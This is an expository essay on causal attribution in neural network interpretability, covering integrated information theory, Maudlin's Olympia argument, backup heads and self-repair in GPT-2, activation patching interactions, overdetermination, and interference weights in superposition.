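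Attention depends on its surroundings more deeply, because softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the other tokens' scores. Suppose that a head can attend to "fox" or "ran", and that only "fox" contributes to the right answer. Without an earlier component, the scores would be 0 for "fox" and 5 for "ran", and "fox" would get less than 1% of the attention. The earlier component lowers the score of "ran" to −5, so "fox" gets more than 99%.

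| Earlier component's effect | Score of "fox" | Score of "ran" | Attention to "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Lowers "ran" by 10 | 0 | −5 | 0.993 |
| Raises "fox" by 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.993 |

Lowering the score of "ran" looks like double prevention, since it stops a competitor that would have kept "fox" from contributing, while raising the score of "fox" by the same amount looks like production. But softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the attention and everything the head does afterwards are the same in both cases.

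Hall discusses a similar problem, in which a neuron fires only when it receives signals from both c and d, so both appear to produce its firing. But the neuron turns out to contain smaller neurons, and the signal from d only stops one of them from inhibiting another. Hall thinks d is a producer when we describe the neuron as a single unit, but not when we describe its insides. If he is right, whether a component produced an output can depend on how finely a researcher divides the network, which makes production less independent of the observer than the intrinsicness thesis suggests.

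One way to isolate the intrinsic part is to hold every attention pattern and rescaling factor at its value from the ordinary run. In a transformer without MLP layers, the output is then a sum over paths. This sum gives what each path contributed to the output, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. MLP layers leave another gap in this account, because whether a neuron is on depends on its inhibitory inputs as well as its excitatory ones.

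Two researchers could agree on every number in a run and still dispute whether G caused the output. Hall and Paul allow that some such disputes may be about words, but think they can still be worth having because how we classify things affects how well we can explain them. The purpose of the question also matters. Hall argues that dependence should guide decisions. A poor player who wants his team to win should stay on the bench if it will win without him, even though he could help produce a victory only by playing. By the same reasoning, an engineer deciding whether to delete G needs to know that y depends on it. Someone tracing the source of y's value needs to know that P supplied it, and would still have to mention G to explain why S didn't cancel it.

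## Integrated information theory and the role of inactive parts

Hall's intrinsicness thesis concerns processes that actually ran. Integrated information theory (IIT) also treats causal structure as intrinsic, but includes in that structure what a system's parts would do in states they are not in. IIT is a theory of consciousness developed mainly by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Its proponents identify an experience with the causal structure of a physical system, such as part of the brain. Critics dispute whether that claim is scientific. One can assess IIT's measure of causal power separately from the claim about consciousness, because the measure applies to any system of interacting units.

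### How a system constrains its own past and future

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from the idea that to exist physically is to have cause–effect power, the ability both to affect things and to be affected. This power is intrinsic when a system exerts it on itself. They measure it with a table of the probability of every next state given every possible current state, with everything outside the system held fixed.

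Take two units, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0). At every step each unit copies the other's last state.

| Current state (A, B) | Next state (A, B) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both units are off. The system's power over its own next state is

effect information = p(next | current) · log₂ [p(next | current) / p(next)]

where p(next) is the average probability of that next state over all current states, each weighted equally. From (0, 0) the next state is certainly (0, 0). The average probability of (0, 0) is ¼, so the effect information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Only one earlier state leads to (0, 0), so a similar formula gives 2 bits about the past. Noise lowers these values. If each unit copied correctly only 90% of the time, the effect information would be 0.81 × log₂ (0.81/0.25), or about 1.37 bits.

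Integrated information, written φ, measures how much of this power the system would lose if divided into parts. Replacing the signal from B to A with a coin flip halves the probability of (0, 0), a loss of 1 bit. Replacing both signals results in a loss of 2 bits. IIT uses the division with the smallest loss per connection cut. Here both divisions lose 1 bit per connection, and in a tie IIT uses the larger total loss, so φ is 2 bits.

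If we now remove the connection from B to A and let A take its state from outside, φ is 0, because cutting a connection that doesn't exist changes nothing. The same is true of every feed-forward network, in which signals never return to an earlier unit. A single forward pass of a transformer has this form. As an abstract network, it therefore has no integrated information, and researchers cannot use φ to tell its important components from its unimportant ones.

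### Intrinsic power and intervention

The "intrinsic" power of a system still involves intervention. Albantakis and colleagues define the table by what happens when someone sets the system to each possible state, and they write its entries with the same "do" that marks an intervention in Pearl's work. They call the power intrinsic because the system exerts it on itself, and because it doesn't depend on which states an observer happens to see. Every state therefore gets equal weight, however rarely it occurs.

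Observation alone could not supply the table. If both units in the example are off, they stay off forever, so their recording is identical to that of two units that switch off at every step whatever their inputs. The example pair has 2 bits of effect information, but the second pair has none, because every state leads to (0, 0), so p(next) is already 1 and the effect information is log₂ 1 = 0.

Researchers don't always have to perform the interventions, though. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) note in *What caused what?* that one can either measure the table by putting the system into every state or build it from each element's input–output function. A trained network's weights supply those functions, so IIT's causal claims fit the modest reading of "without intervention".

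The calculation soon becomes impossible as units are added, because each on-or-off unit doubles the number of states. The main examples in the 2022 paper have no more than six units.

Equal weighting is also a drawback for someone studying what a network normally does. In the two-neuron network from the first section, neuron B is off on every input, so an average over B's possible values would mostly describe situations that never arise.

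### Inactive and inactivated units

In IIT, an inactive unit can have a causal role because its being off constrains the system, provided that it could have been on. In the copying pair, A will be off at the next step because B is off now. Fixing B permanently at 0 leaves both units off, as before, but reduces the pair's integrated information from 2 bits to zero because B can no longer be on.

Albantakis and colleagues distinguish inactive units, which are off but could turn on, from inactivated units, which are fixed at off. They compare the two in a network of five units by counting "distinctions", which are groups of units that constrain the system's past and future in a way their members don't separately. They also calculate Φ, the sum of the integrated information of the distinctions and of the overlaps between them. With unit E on, the network has 21 distinctions and a Φ of 10.79.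 With E off, it has a similar number of distinctions and a somewhat higher Φ. When they fix E at off, the system shrinks to the other four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.31.

Setting a unit to zero doesn't change the network's output if the unit is already at zero, but under IIT, permanently ablating the same unit is a large loss. This is because Φ describes what the system can do to itself from its present state, not what its output would have been without the unit.

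### What caused what in a feed-forward network

IIT's proponents have also developed an account of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. This account does apply to feed-forward networks. Albantakis and colleagues motivate it with AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, arguing that someone could record every parameter and activation and still not know what caused a particular move.

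Their example has two logic gates, each of which takes both gates' last states as its inputs. The OR gate turns on if at least one input is on, and the AND gate only if both are. At one moment OR is on and AND is off, and a step later the same is true. To find out whether an earlier state x had an effect on a later state y, they calculate

effect ratio = log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / p(y)]

Here p(y | do(x)) averages over all states of the other gate, and p(y) averages over all states of both. A positive ratio means that x made y more likely.

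| Earlier state | Later state | p(y \| do(x)) | p(y) | Effect ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR on | OR on | 1 | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| OR on | AND off | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.585 |
| AND off | AND off | 1 | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| AND off | OR on | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.585 |

The silent AND gate's effect is exactly as strong as the active OR gate's, because when the AND gate is off, it is guaranteed to be off again. The negative ratios don't count as effects.

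Two states can also have a joint cause. "OR on" and "AND off" together imply that exactly one gate was on one step earlier, which leaves two equally likely pasts, so the actual past has probability ½. If we infer each gate's past only from its own present state, the actual past has probability ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9. The pair therefore provides log₂(½ ÷ 4/9), or 0.17 bits, more than the two gates do separately.

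The account handles a case of preemption that single ablations miss. If A, B and y in the two-neuron network are treated as on-or-off units, with y an OR gate, then A is on and B is off at the last step when x = 1. A being on raises the probability that y is on from 0.75 to 1, so A has an effect on y. B being off lowers that probability from 0.75 to 0.5, so B has none. These results agree with the direct contributions of A and B, although A's removal effect is 0.

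This success is limited to direct steps. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method over several steps would ignore the actual values in between, so it can't yet resolve some puzzles about chains of causes. The figure of 0.75 also averages over four combinations of A and B, including the two with B on, which never occur in an ordinary run.

### Olympia and the rock

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that parts which do nothing cannot affect what a running system experiences. He opposes the theory that running the right program is enough for consciousness. He imagines Klara, a machine that runs such a program using a row of water troughs as its memory. For one starting pattern of full and empty troughs, he arranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. A simple arm can then make all of Klara's changes by moving along the row, filling some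 troughs and emptying others.

The arm isn't running the program, since it would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained. So Maudlin attaches a float to each trough and connects each float to a jammed copy of Klara, which takes over if the water level differs from the one the arm's routine was built for. The whole machine, which he calls Olympia, would respond correctly to any pattern, so it runs the program. But on the original pattern, no float moves, every copy of Klara stays still, and the arm carries out the whole routine.

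If running the program is enough for an experience, Olympia has one and the arm alone doesn't, even though the same physical events occur in both. Maudlin then imagines hanging a strip of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. The strips would prevent the copies from taking over, so Olympia would no longer be running the program and, on this view, would no longer have the experience.

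Maudlin argues that physical activity can be the same even when the counterfactuals differ. In his example, removing pins that a pinball never touches changes where other balls would go, but this ball follows the same path for the same reasons.

IIT's proponents have to reject Maudlin's premise that experience depends only on current activity, because on their theory a unit that could fire but doesn't contributes differently from one that has been disabled. Maudlin would find this hard to believe. He imagines recording a brain before and after someone cuts an unused connection, with every neuron firing identically in both recordings. He thinks researchers should infer the same experience both times. The person's reports could not settle the matter, since identical activity would produce identical reports.

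Unused structure also looks essential in a different puzzle, about when a physical system implements a computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose an automaton goes from state P to Q and back to P. A rock is in slightly different physical states at noon, 12:01 and 12:02, so we can label the first and third "P" and the second "Q". Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that this isn't implementation, because the system must also be such that it would make the right transitions in circumstances that did not arise, and the labels don't guarantee that it would.

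But Olympia's idle machinery provides exactly these transitions. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that over a limited time, any open system reproduces the sequence of states an automaton goes through on one run. According to *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, he agrees with Maudlin that missing counterfactuals could remove consciousness only if physicalism were false.

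Defenders of computation have answered Maudlin in other ways. *Conscious Computations* argues that he confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computations a machine actually carries out. *Olympia and Other O-Machines* classifies machines by the basic operations someone could intervene on. By that standard, Olympia still computes, but it belongs with Turing's O-machines, which get some of their steps from an outside source, so we can learn little from it about ordinary Turing machines. This reply seems promising because it identifies a difference in how Olympia works, whereas Maudlin's argument compares only which parts move.

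For neural networks, much of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether a part helps produce the output of a particular run from whether it affects which function the network computes. Idle parts don't help produce the output, but they can affect the function. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) and one that always returns 1 give the same output at x = 1, but running both on x = −1 tells them apart without any intervention on their components. Neuron B is a more extreme case than Olympia's spare machinery because no input ever activates it. Whether B matters to what the network implements depends on whether Chalmers's requirement covers only other inputs or also internal states, such as A being off while x = 1.

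### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues published an objection to IIT based on its emphasis on internal structure. A recurrent network, in which signals loop back, can be "unfolded" into a feed-forward one by giving each time step its own copy of the units. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains that this works for any recurrent network that runs for a finite time. For example, unfolding three steps of the copying pair requires a separate pair of units for each step, with each pair connected only to the next.

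The two networks behave identically, but according to IIT the recurrent one can be conscious and the feed-forward one cannot. Researchers test theories of consciousness by comparing their predictions with what people report. Unfolding a recurrent network into a feed-forward one changes IIT's prediction but not the reports. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) describes critics' conclusion that IIT therefore lies outside science.

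*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about what finite experiments can certify, gives an exact example. A recurrent network of four noisy units has a φ of 0.28 bits, while a feed-forward chain with the same relation between input and output after two updates has a φ of 0. Recording a single interior unit is enough to distinguish the two, which no experiment limited to that input and output can do.

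Albantakis and colleagues accept that systems can behave the same way but differ in experience. They compare three small machines that each count eight coins before opening a gate. All three go through equivalent cycles of eight overall states, but their units are connected differently. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another has a Φ of 3.64. The third has a φ of 0 as a whole, because one of its units affects the other two but is not affected by them. IIT starts from the features of one's own experience, and its proponents extend it to other systems once it explains the human brain, so in their view function was never the evidence for consciousness. Other researchers have disputed the unfolding argument's assumptions, and Herzog, Schurger and Doerig replied in 2021 that appealing to first-person experience cannot successfully defend theories like IIT.

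The objection is strong against a theory that can be publicly tested only through behaviour. It doesn't undermine causal claims about the components of a neural network, because researchers can inspect the weights and activations directly. They look inside networks because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways.

### The chip and the network it runs

IIT applies to physical systems, so the φ it assigns to a computer depends on the hardware. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that a digital computer could in principle reproduce any human function and still experience nothing, or nothing much like human experience, because of its physical organisation. The copying pair has a φ of 2 as an abstract network, but when a program simulates it, the two memory cells that store A and B don't act on each other directly. A processor reads one value and writes another, using circuits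 that it also uses for everything else. Conversely, a transformer's forward pass has a φ of 0 as an abstract network, but this doesn't determine the φ of a chip whose circuits contain feedback.

Interpretability researchers make claims about the abstract network, which stays the same, apart from rounding, when it runs on a different chip. Their interventions also change the abstract network rather than the hardware, since ablating a neuron leaves every part of the chip working.

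Whether a part is inert can also depend on the level of description. Neuron B is silent in the abstract network, but a chip running an ordinary matrix multiplication still calculates B's zero, stores it and multiplies it by B's output weight, even though the result adds nothing to y. Maudlin's argument about motionless machinery doesn't apply directly to a silent neuron, because the chip does physical work to produce the zero.

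## Backup components: when removing a part changes nothing

Removing neuron A from the two-neuron network leaves the output at 1, although A had supplied all of it. People who judge a part by the effect of removing it must conclude that A did nothing, while those who judge it by what it produces credit A with the whole output. This dispute matters because language models also behave this way.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

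The classic case is GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. In 2022, Kevin Wang and others identified three name-mover heads that help write the correct name to the output. When they removed all three, other heads took over, and they labelled eight of these "backup name movers". In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported a similar effect for whole layers. After they ablated an attention layer, later layers changed their behaviour and partly compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, and researchers now usually call it self-repair.

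*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the handover in GPT-2 again. The margin in the table is the correct name's logit minus the other name's.

| Condition | Margin | Direct contribution of the eight backups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 2.57 | 0.57 |
| Three name movers removed | 2.29 | 1.68 |

Removing the three name movers together lowered the margin by 0.28. But when Gong and colleagues also froze the eight backups at their ordinary outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This second drop is only half of the increase in the backups' direct contribution, so other components may have compensated in turn. The backups were already contributing before the name movers were removed, so they are only partly reserves.

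The label "backup" covers heads that behave quite differently. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured each head's effect with the name movers intact and with them ablated. With the name movers ablated, one backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another backup switched from harming the answer to helping it, as its effect rose from −0.36 to 0.24. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers hardly changed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from a different prompt, whereas Gong and colleagues set them to zero, so some of the disagreement about which heads are backups may come from the method of removal.

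Compensation can make a large ablation less harmful than a small one. In the same experiments, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push the output towards the wrong name when it is missing.

### How a network makes up for a missing part

Self-repair can also occur without a spare component switching on. Gong and colleagues credit a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda with identifying two ways this happens. First, if removing a component shortens the residual stream vector, the rescaling before the unembedding amplifies what remains. Second, if later heads normally cancel part of what a head writes, removing that head also ends the cancellation, so the output changes by less than the head's contribution.

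To test whether rescaling explains the GPT-2 case, Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their ordinary values. The documented backup heads still showed about 80% of the growth in their effects, so most of this repair comes from the heads themselves.

These mechanisms should be described differently. A researcher could reasonably describe a head that switches on when another fails as a backup. But rescaling is a side effect of the architecture, and it would be misleading to say that the rest of the stream is there to replace the missing head.

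### The interaction inside a patching effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain why noising and denoising, the two directions of activation patching, can disagree about a component. The gap between the two effects is an interaction:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = y(clean) − y(denoised) − y(noised) + y(corrupted)

For neuron A, with x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the corrupted one, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which exactly cancels the denoising effect of 1. The name mover with the largest denoising effect in GPT-2 comes close to this pattern. Its denoising effect is 2.58 and its interaction is −2.28, so its noising effect is only 0.29. Among the 144 heads, it ranks first by denoising effect and twelfth by noising effect.

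The interaction is zero if the later computation responds linearly between the two inputs, and it tends to grow with the distance between the activations. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore matters a great deal. The two rankings of GPT-2's heads had a correlation of 0.92 when that prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it contained three different names, so that none was repeated.

Denoising can miss components that noising finds, so it isn't simply the better test. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repeated name and pass on its position. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them there, because restoring a single head can do little in a prompt where no name repeats. A negative interaction suggests that something else may cover for a component, while a positive one suggests that the component needs others to be working before it has much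 effect.

### Two components that are each enough

A backup waits until it is needed. In overdetermination, by contrast, two causes are active at once and either would have been enough, as when two rocks hit a bottle together. Mueller argues that single ablations systematically miss such causes. The simplest network that shows this has a cap on its output:

A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x)

y = min(1, A + B)

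At x = 1 both neurons are 1 and the sum is 2, but the cap holds y at 1. Removing either neuron leaves the sum at 1, so each removal effect is 0. A small change to either neuron also doesn't change y, so each derivative is 0.

Averaging each neuron's effect over other states of the network gives a more sensible answer. Suppose x rises steadily from 0 to 1. Until x reaches ½, each neuron raises y at full rate, and after that neither has any effect, so integrated gradients gives each neuron ½. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, give the same result. To compute them, one removes every component, restores the components one at a time, and averages the change each makes over all orders. Here the first neuron restored raises y from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

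It helps to put these scores next to those for the two-neuron network, where B is only a backup.

| Measure at x = 1 | Capped: A | Capped: B | Two-neuron: A | Two-neuron: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, x from 0 to 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Direct contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same for both networks because every combination of zero ablations gives the same result in each. In both networks, y is 0 if both neurons are removed and 1 otherwise. No method that relies only on these results can distinguish a working component from a silent backup. The ordinary activations do distinguish them, since B is 1 in one network and 0 in the other.

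The direct contributions in the capped network add up to 2 because they leave out the cap. A ReLU network can implement the cap with a third neuron, C = ReLU(A + B − 1), so that y = A + B − C. At x = 1 the contributions are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to the output. Removing A takes away its contribution of 1 but also switches off C, which adds 1 back. This account is more informative than assigning A and B shares of one half each, because it explains why removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

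Mueller says ordinary ablation would find a preempting cause and miss only its backup. This holds when the backup is weaker than the component it replaces, but ablation misses both when the backup is a perfect substitute, as in the two-neuron network.

He also pointed out in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components in these models usually add up and so remain visible. The GPT-2 results are not a clear example of overdetermination. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, but the backups' contribution also tripled once the name movers were gone. This is mostly backup, with some overlap when nothing has been removed.

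### Dependence that stops partway along a chain

Mueller's other problem is the one that Billy's trip raised for dependence: if y depends on Q, and Q on P, it doesn't follow that y depends on P. A small network with this structure is

Q = P

y = 1 + Q − P

When P is 1, y is 1. Setting Q to 0 while P stays at 1 changes y to 0. Setting P to 0 also changes Q to 0, but y stays at 1 because P affects y by two routes whose effects cancel.

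The inference is safe if Q is a bottleneck through which everything from P must pass, and if P can set Q to any of its possible values. Mueller thinks single neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions in a real network. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too large a unit to explain much.

As a result, a circuit can lack its early stages. Mueller gives the example of Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1 to 3. Marks and others had earlier used sparse autoencoder features to find a circuit for this behaviour. The circuit included a layer-3 attention feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing in the circuit fed into it. Their method had kept only features with a large enough effect on the final prediction.

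Mueller reran the method, targeting the layer-3 feature's activation instead of the model's prediction, and found the missing stages. Some features in the first layer detect particular numbers, features in the next layer respond to lists of numbers in any order, and features in the layer after that respond to increasing sequences. A parallel route starts with commas and narrows to commas within lists of numbers. The search also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts.

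Mueller recommends keeping some of these local dependencies and using varied data to discard the incidental ones, because keeping all of them would make the circuit unreadable. Weights have an advantage here because the strength of a connection between two features doesn't depend on what happens later in the network. A researcher can therefore trace how a feature arises without first showing that removing its inputs changes the model's answer.

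### Disagreement between patching and ablation without self-repair

Removing a component can have little effect even when no other component compensates for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) studies a simplified network in which several components add to a single score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Suppose two components each add 1 on one input and −0.5 on another, giving scores of 2 and −1. Removing either component changes the scores to 1 and −0.5, but their signs, and therefore the answers, stay the same.

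| Change to one component on the second input | New score | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in its value from the first input | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Remove it | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | No |

Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its two values, while removing it changes the score by its value on this input. Either change can be large when the other is small. Here, patching either component is enough to flip the answer, but removing either one alone doesn't flip it, even though no other part of the network changed in response.

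The theory also predicts what happens when an ablation removes everything that distinguishes two such inputs. If the removed contributions average to zero over the pair, both scores become the average of the original two. For instance, if the scores are 2 and −1 and the removed contributions are 1.5 and −1.5, both scores become 0.5. The network then gives the first input's answer to both inputs, a predictable failure that Khemais calls conditional collapse.

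He tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up a value from a key. In one format the prompt contains the key itself, and in the other it contains a code that the network has to decode into the key. In one trained network, removing part of a single attention head made it wrongly decode the plain keys on 93% of test inputs, while it still answered 96% of the coded ones correctly. Removing part of the same layer's MLP as well made the network treat 98% of the coded keys as plain and answer almost all the plain ones correctly. Whether the MLP appears to help or hurt with plain keys therefore depends on whether the head is intact.

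The simplified theory can't produce this reversal if both ablations meet its conditions. It assumes that each remaining component contributes what it did before, but an MLP reads a stream that includes the head's output. If r is the stream after attention, η is what the ablation removes from it, and g is the normalisation followed by the MLP, then removing the head changes the MLP's output by

g(r − η) − g(r)

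This is the weight-editing counterpart of the interaction in patching effects. Khemais measured how far such reactions moved the score in 39 ablations of five networks. The further they moved it, the less often the theory predicted the ablated network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that cleanly separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 ablations misclassified nine of the full 39. A larger interaction is a reason to trust an additive account less, but so far there is no established threshold.

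### What it costs to intervene more carefully

An interventionist can answer most of these cases with a better experiment, such as holding the backups at their ordinary values while removing a component. This method gives A its full effect of 1 in the two-neuron network, and it exposed part of the repair in GPT-2. But the researcher first has to identify the backups or freeze everything downstream, and either way the network ends up in a state it would not reach by itself. The method also doesn't help in the capped network, because y stays at 1 when A is removed and B is held at 1.

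Another option is to remove components in sets. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so nobody can try them all. Gong and colleagues avoid the full search by starting from a set S that a researcher already believes to be important. For every other head u they calculate

score = (size of u's effect once S is gone) − (size of u's effect in the intact model)

For 141 candidate heads, this takes 283 runs over the test prompts. On the indirect object task, a documented backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. But only four of the eight documented backups ranked in the top eight. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

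Gong and colleagues also prove that some intervention of this kind can be unavoidable for anyone who scores components separately. Let q be 1 when the main path is present and 0 when it isn't, and let the output be

q + (1 − q)·b

When q = 1, the backup b can be active and still have a derivative of 0 and a removal effect of 0. An irrelevant component can have the same activation, derivative and removal effect, so no score based only on those three values can tell the two apart. But this proof doesn't cover scores that also use the weights, and in this example we can read what b does from the formula, without any experiment.

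Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers in ordinary runs. This ranking required no removals, and it placed a documented backup above another head 93% of the time, almost as often as their own method did. However, the heads it selected matched the documented backups less closely as a group. Removing them along with the name movers gave a margin 1.79 away from the result of removing the documented backups, compared with 0.99 for the heads that their own method chose. Ordinary activations can therefore help identify likely backups, at least when someone already knows the main heads, but heads that are active together need not do the same job.

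A third approach removes many random sets of components and fits a simple model to the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) call their version COAR in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For each input, COAR uses linear regression to give every component a weight, then estimates the output as a constant plus the weights of the components left in place. They tested these estimates on new random ablations of three image classifiers. The last two columns give the correlation with the true result, first for COAR and then for a prediction that adds up the effects of single removals.

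| Network | Components | Random ablations | COAR | Single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

COAR predicts joint removals much better than single removals do, but it takes a very large number of runs. Its weights also depend on the fraction of components the researcher removes at a time. In the capped network, removing A matters only when B is gone, and vice versa, so if each neuron has a probability p of being removed, the regression gives each a weight of p. With half the components removed, the weight is ½, the same as the Shapley value. Shah and colleagues removed 5% in the two larger networks. At that rate, each component of a perfectly redundant pair would get a weight of 0.05, even though removing both would destroy the output. COAR would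 give A and B in the two-neuron network the same weights as in the capped network, since it uses only the results of ablation.

The decomposition method of Braun and colleagues is stricter because it requires every set that includes the important components to reproduce the output. On the capped network, either A or B alone meets this requirement whatever happens to the other, so there are two equally small answers.

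### Settling a disputed case

When removing a component changes nothing, there are at least four possible explanations: it produced the output while a backup stayed inactive, it was the inactive backup, it and another component were both active and either was sufficient alone, or it was irrelevant. These tests distinguish the four cases in the small networks. Each entry is the resulting change in y, and "partner" means the other neuron.

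| Component | Remove it alone | Remove it with its partner held at its ordinary value | Remove it after its partner has gone | Restore it in the run on x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer with a backup (two-neuron A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup (two-neuron B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One of two sufficient parts (capped A or B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is different, so intervention can tell the components apart if the researcher knows which partner to test. Direct contribution is a good starting point because measuring it takes one ordinary run and separates the two components that were supplying output from the two that weren't. It can't separate a backup from an irrelevant neuron, since both contribute 0. To do that, the researcher has to remove the partner or work out from the weights what would happen if it were removed.

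Which evidence is better also depends on the question. In GPT-2, the name movers' direct contributions show where the correct name came from, provided that no later component erased what they wrote. The 0.28 shows how well the model can do without the name movers. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour also needs to know about the backup heads, and the evidence that these take over in GPT-2 came from removing the name movers.

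In a trained model, most entries in such a table would be fractions. GPT-2's backups supply 0.57 of the margin before the name movers fail and 1.68 afterwards. The tests can therefore show how much a head acts as a contributor or as a reserve, but they won't always place it in a single row.

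## Large weights that have no useful effect

Researchers who infer causal roles from the weights can overestimate a connection's importance, because a strong connection between two components may do nothing useful on any text the model was trained to predict. If such connections are common, the size of a weight is poor evidence of its causal role. Ablation can lead to the opposite error, because backups can compensate for an important component when researchers remove it.

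These connections are virtual weights between distant components. An interference weight is one that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because many connections share too few dimensions.

### Five connections through two dimensions

Suppose a network has five sources and five targets, each numbered 1 to 5, and each source should switch on only the target with the same number. All the signals have to pass through a two-dimensional space. Each source writes along one direction and each target reads along one, so the virtual weight between them is the dot product of the two directions. At most two directions in this space can be at right angles to each other, so a reasonable compromise is to space the five sources evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and have each target read along its own source's direction.

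Each source then has a virtual weight of 1 to its own target, 0.31 to each of the two neighbouring targets and −0.81 to each of the other two. The task required 5 connections, but the network has 25. Olah, Turner and Conerly call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). It follows from superposition in the features, and finding the right features doesn't remove it.

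If each target subtracts 0.31 from its total input and applies ReLU, the outputs are as follows.

| Active sources (each at 1) | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one source is ever active at a time, setting any of the 20 extra weights to zero changes no output. The subtraction removes the interference but also shrinks the correct value from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this side effect for toy models generally. If sources 1 and 3 are active together, the weights of −0.81 turn off both correct targets, and two weights of 0.31 turn on a wrong one.

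But if sources 1 and 2 are active together, the weights between them raise both targets to exactly the right value. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between features can be useful in this way when the features are correlated. So the same weights can be irrelevant, harmful or helpful, depending on which sources occur together in the input distribution, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

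Training puts little pressure on a network to prevent overlap between features that never occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that mutually exclusive features, such as different short sequences of tokens, are well suited to superposition for this reason. Olah and his coauthors trained a toy network on two sets of features that never occurred together. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative, so two features can have a large weight between them because they never occur together.

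Training also can't correct one virtual weight at a time. Turning target 3's direction until it is perpendicular to source 1 would change its dot products with the other four sources.

### Writing out a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They left out normalisation and biases so they could multiply the matrices exactly. They also replaced the MLP layer with a 4,096-feature transcoder, the wider and sparser substitute described earlier.

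They then gave every pair of connected items its own virtual weight. An "input" in the table is either one of 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions in the text.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to logit, through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to feature, through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
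| Input to input, in a head's attention scores | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The expanded version gives the same output as the original if you add back the transcoder's error.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The logits are the sum of a direct path from the current token and position, a path through attention and a path through the MLP layer. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but the model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

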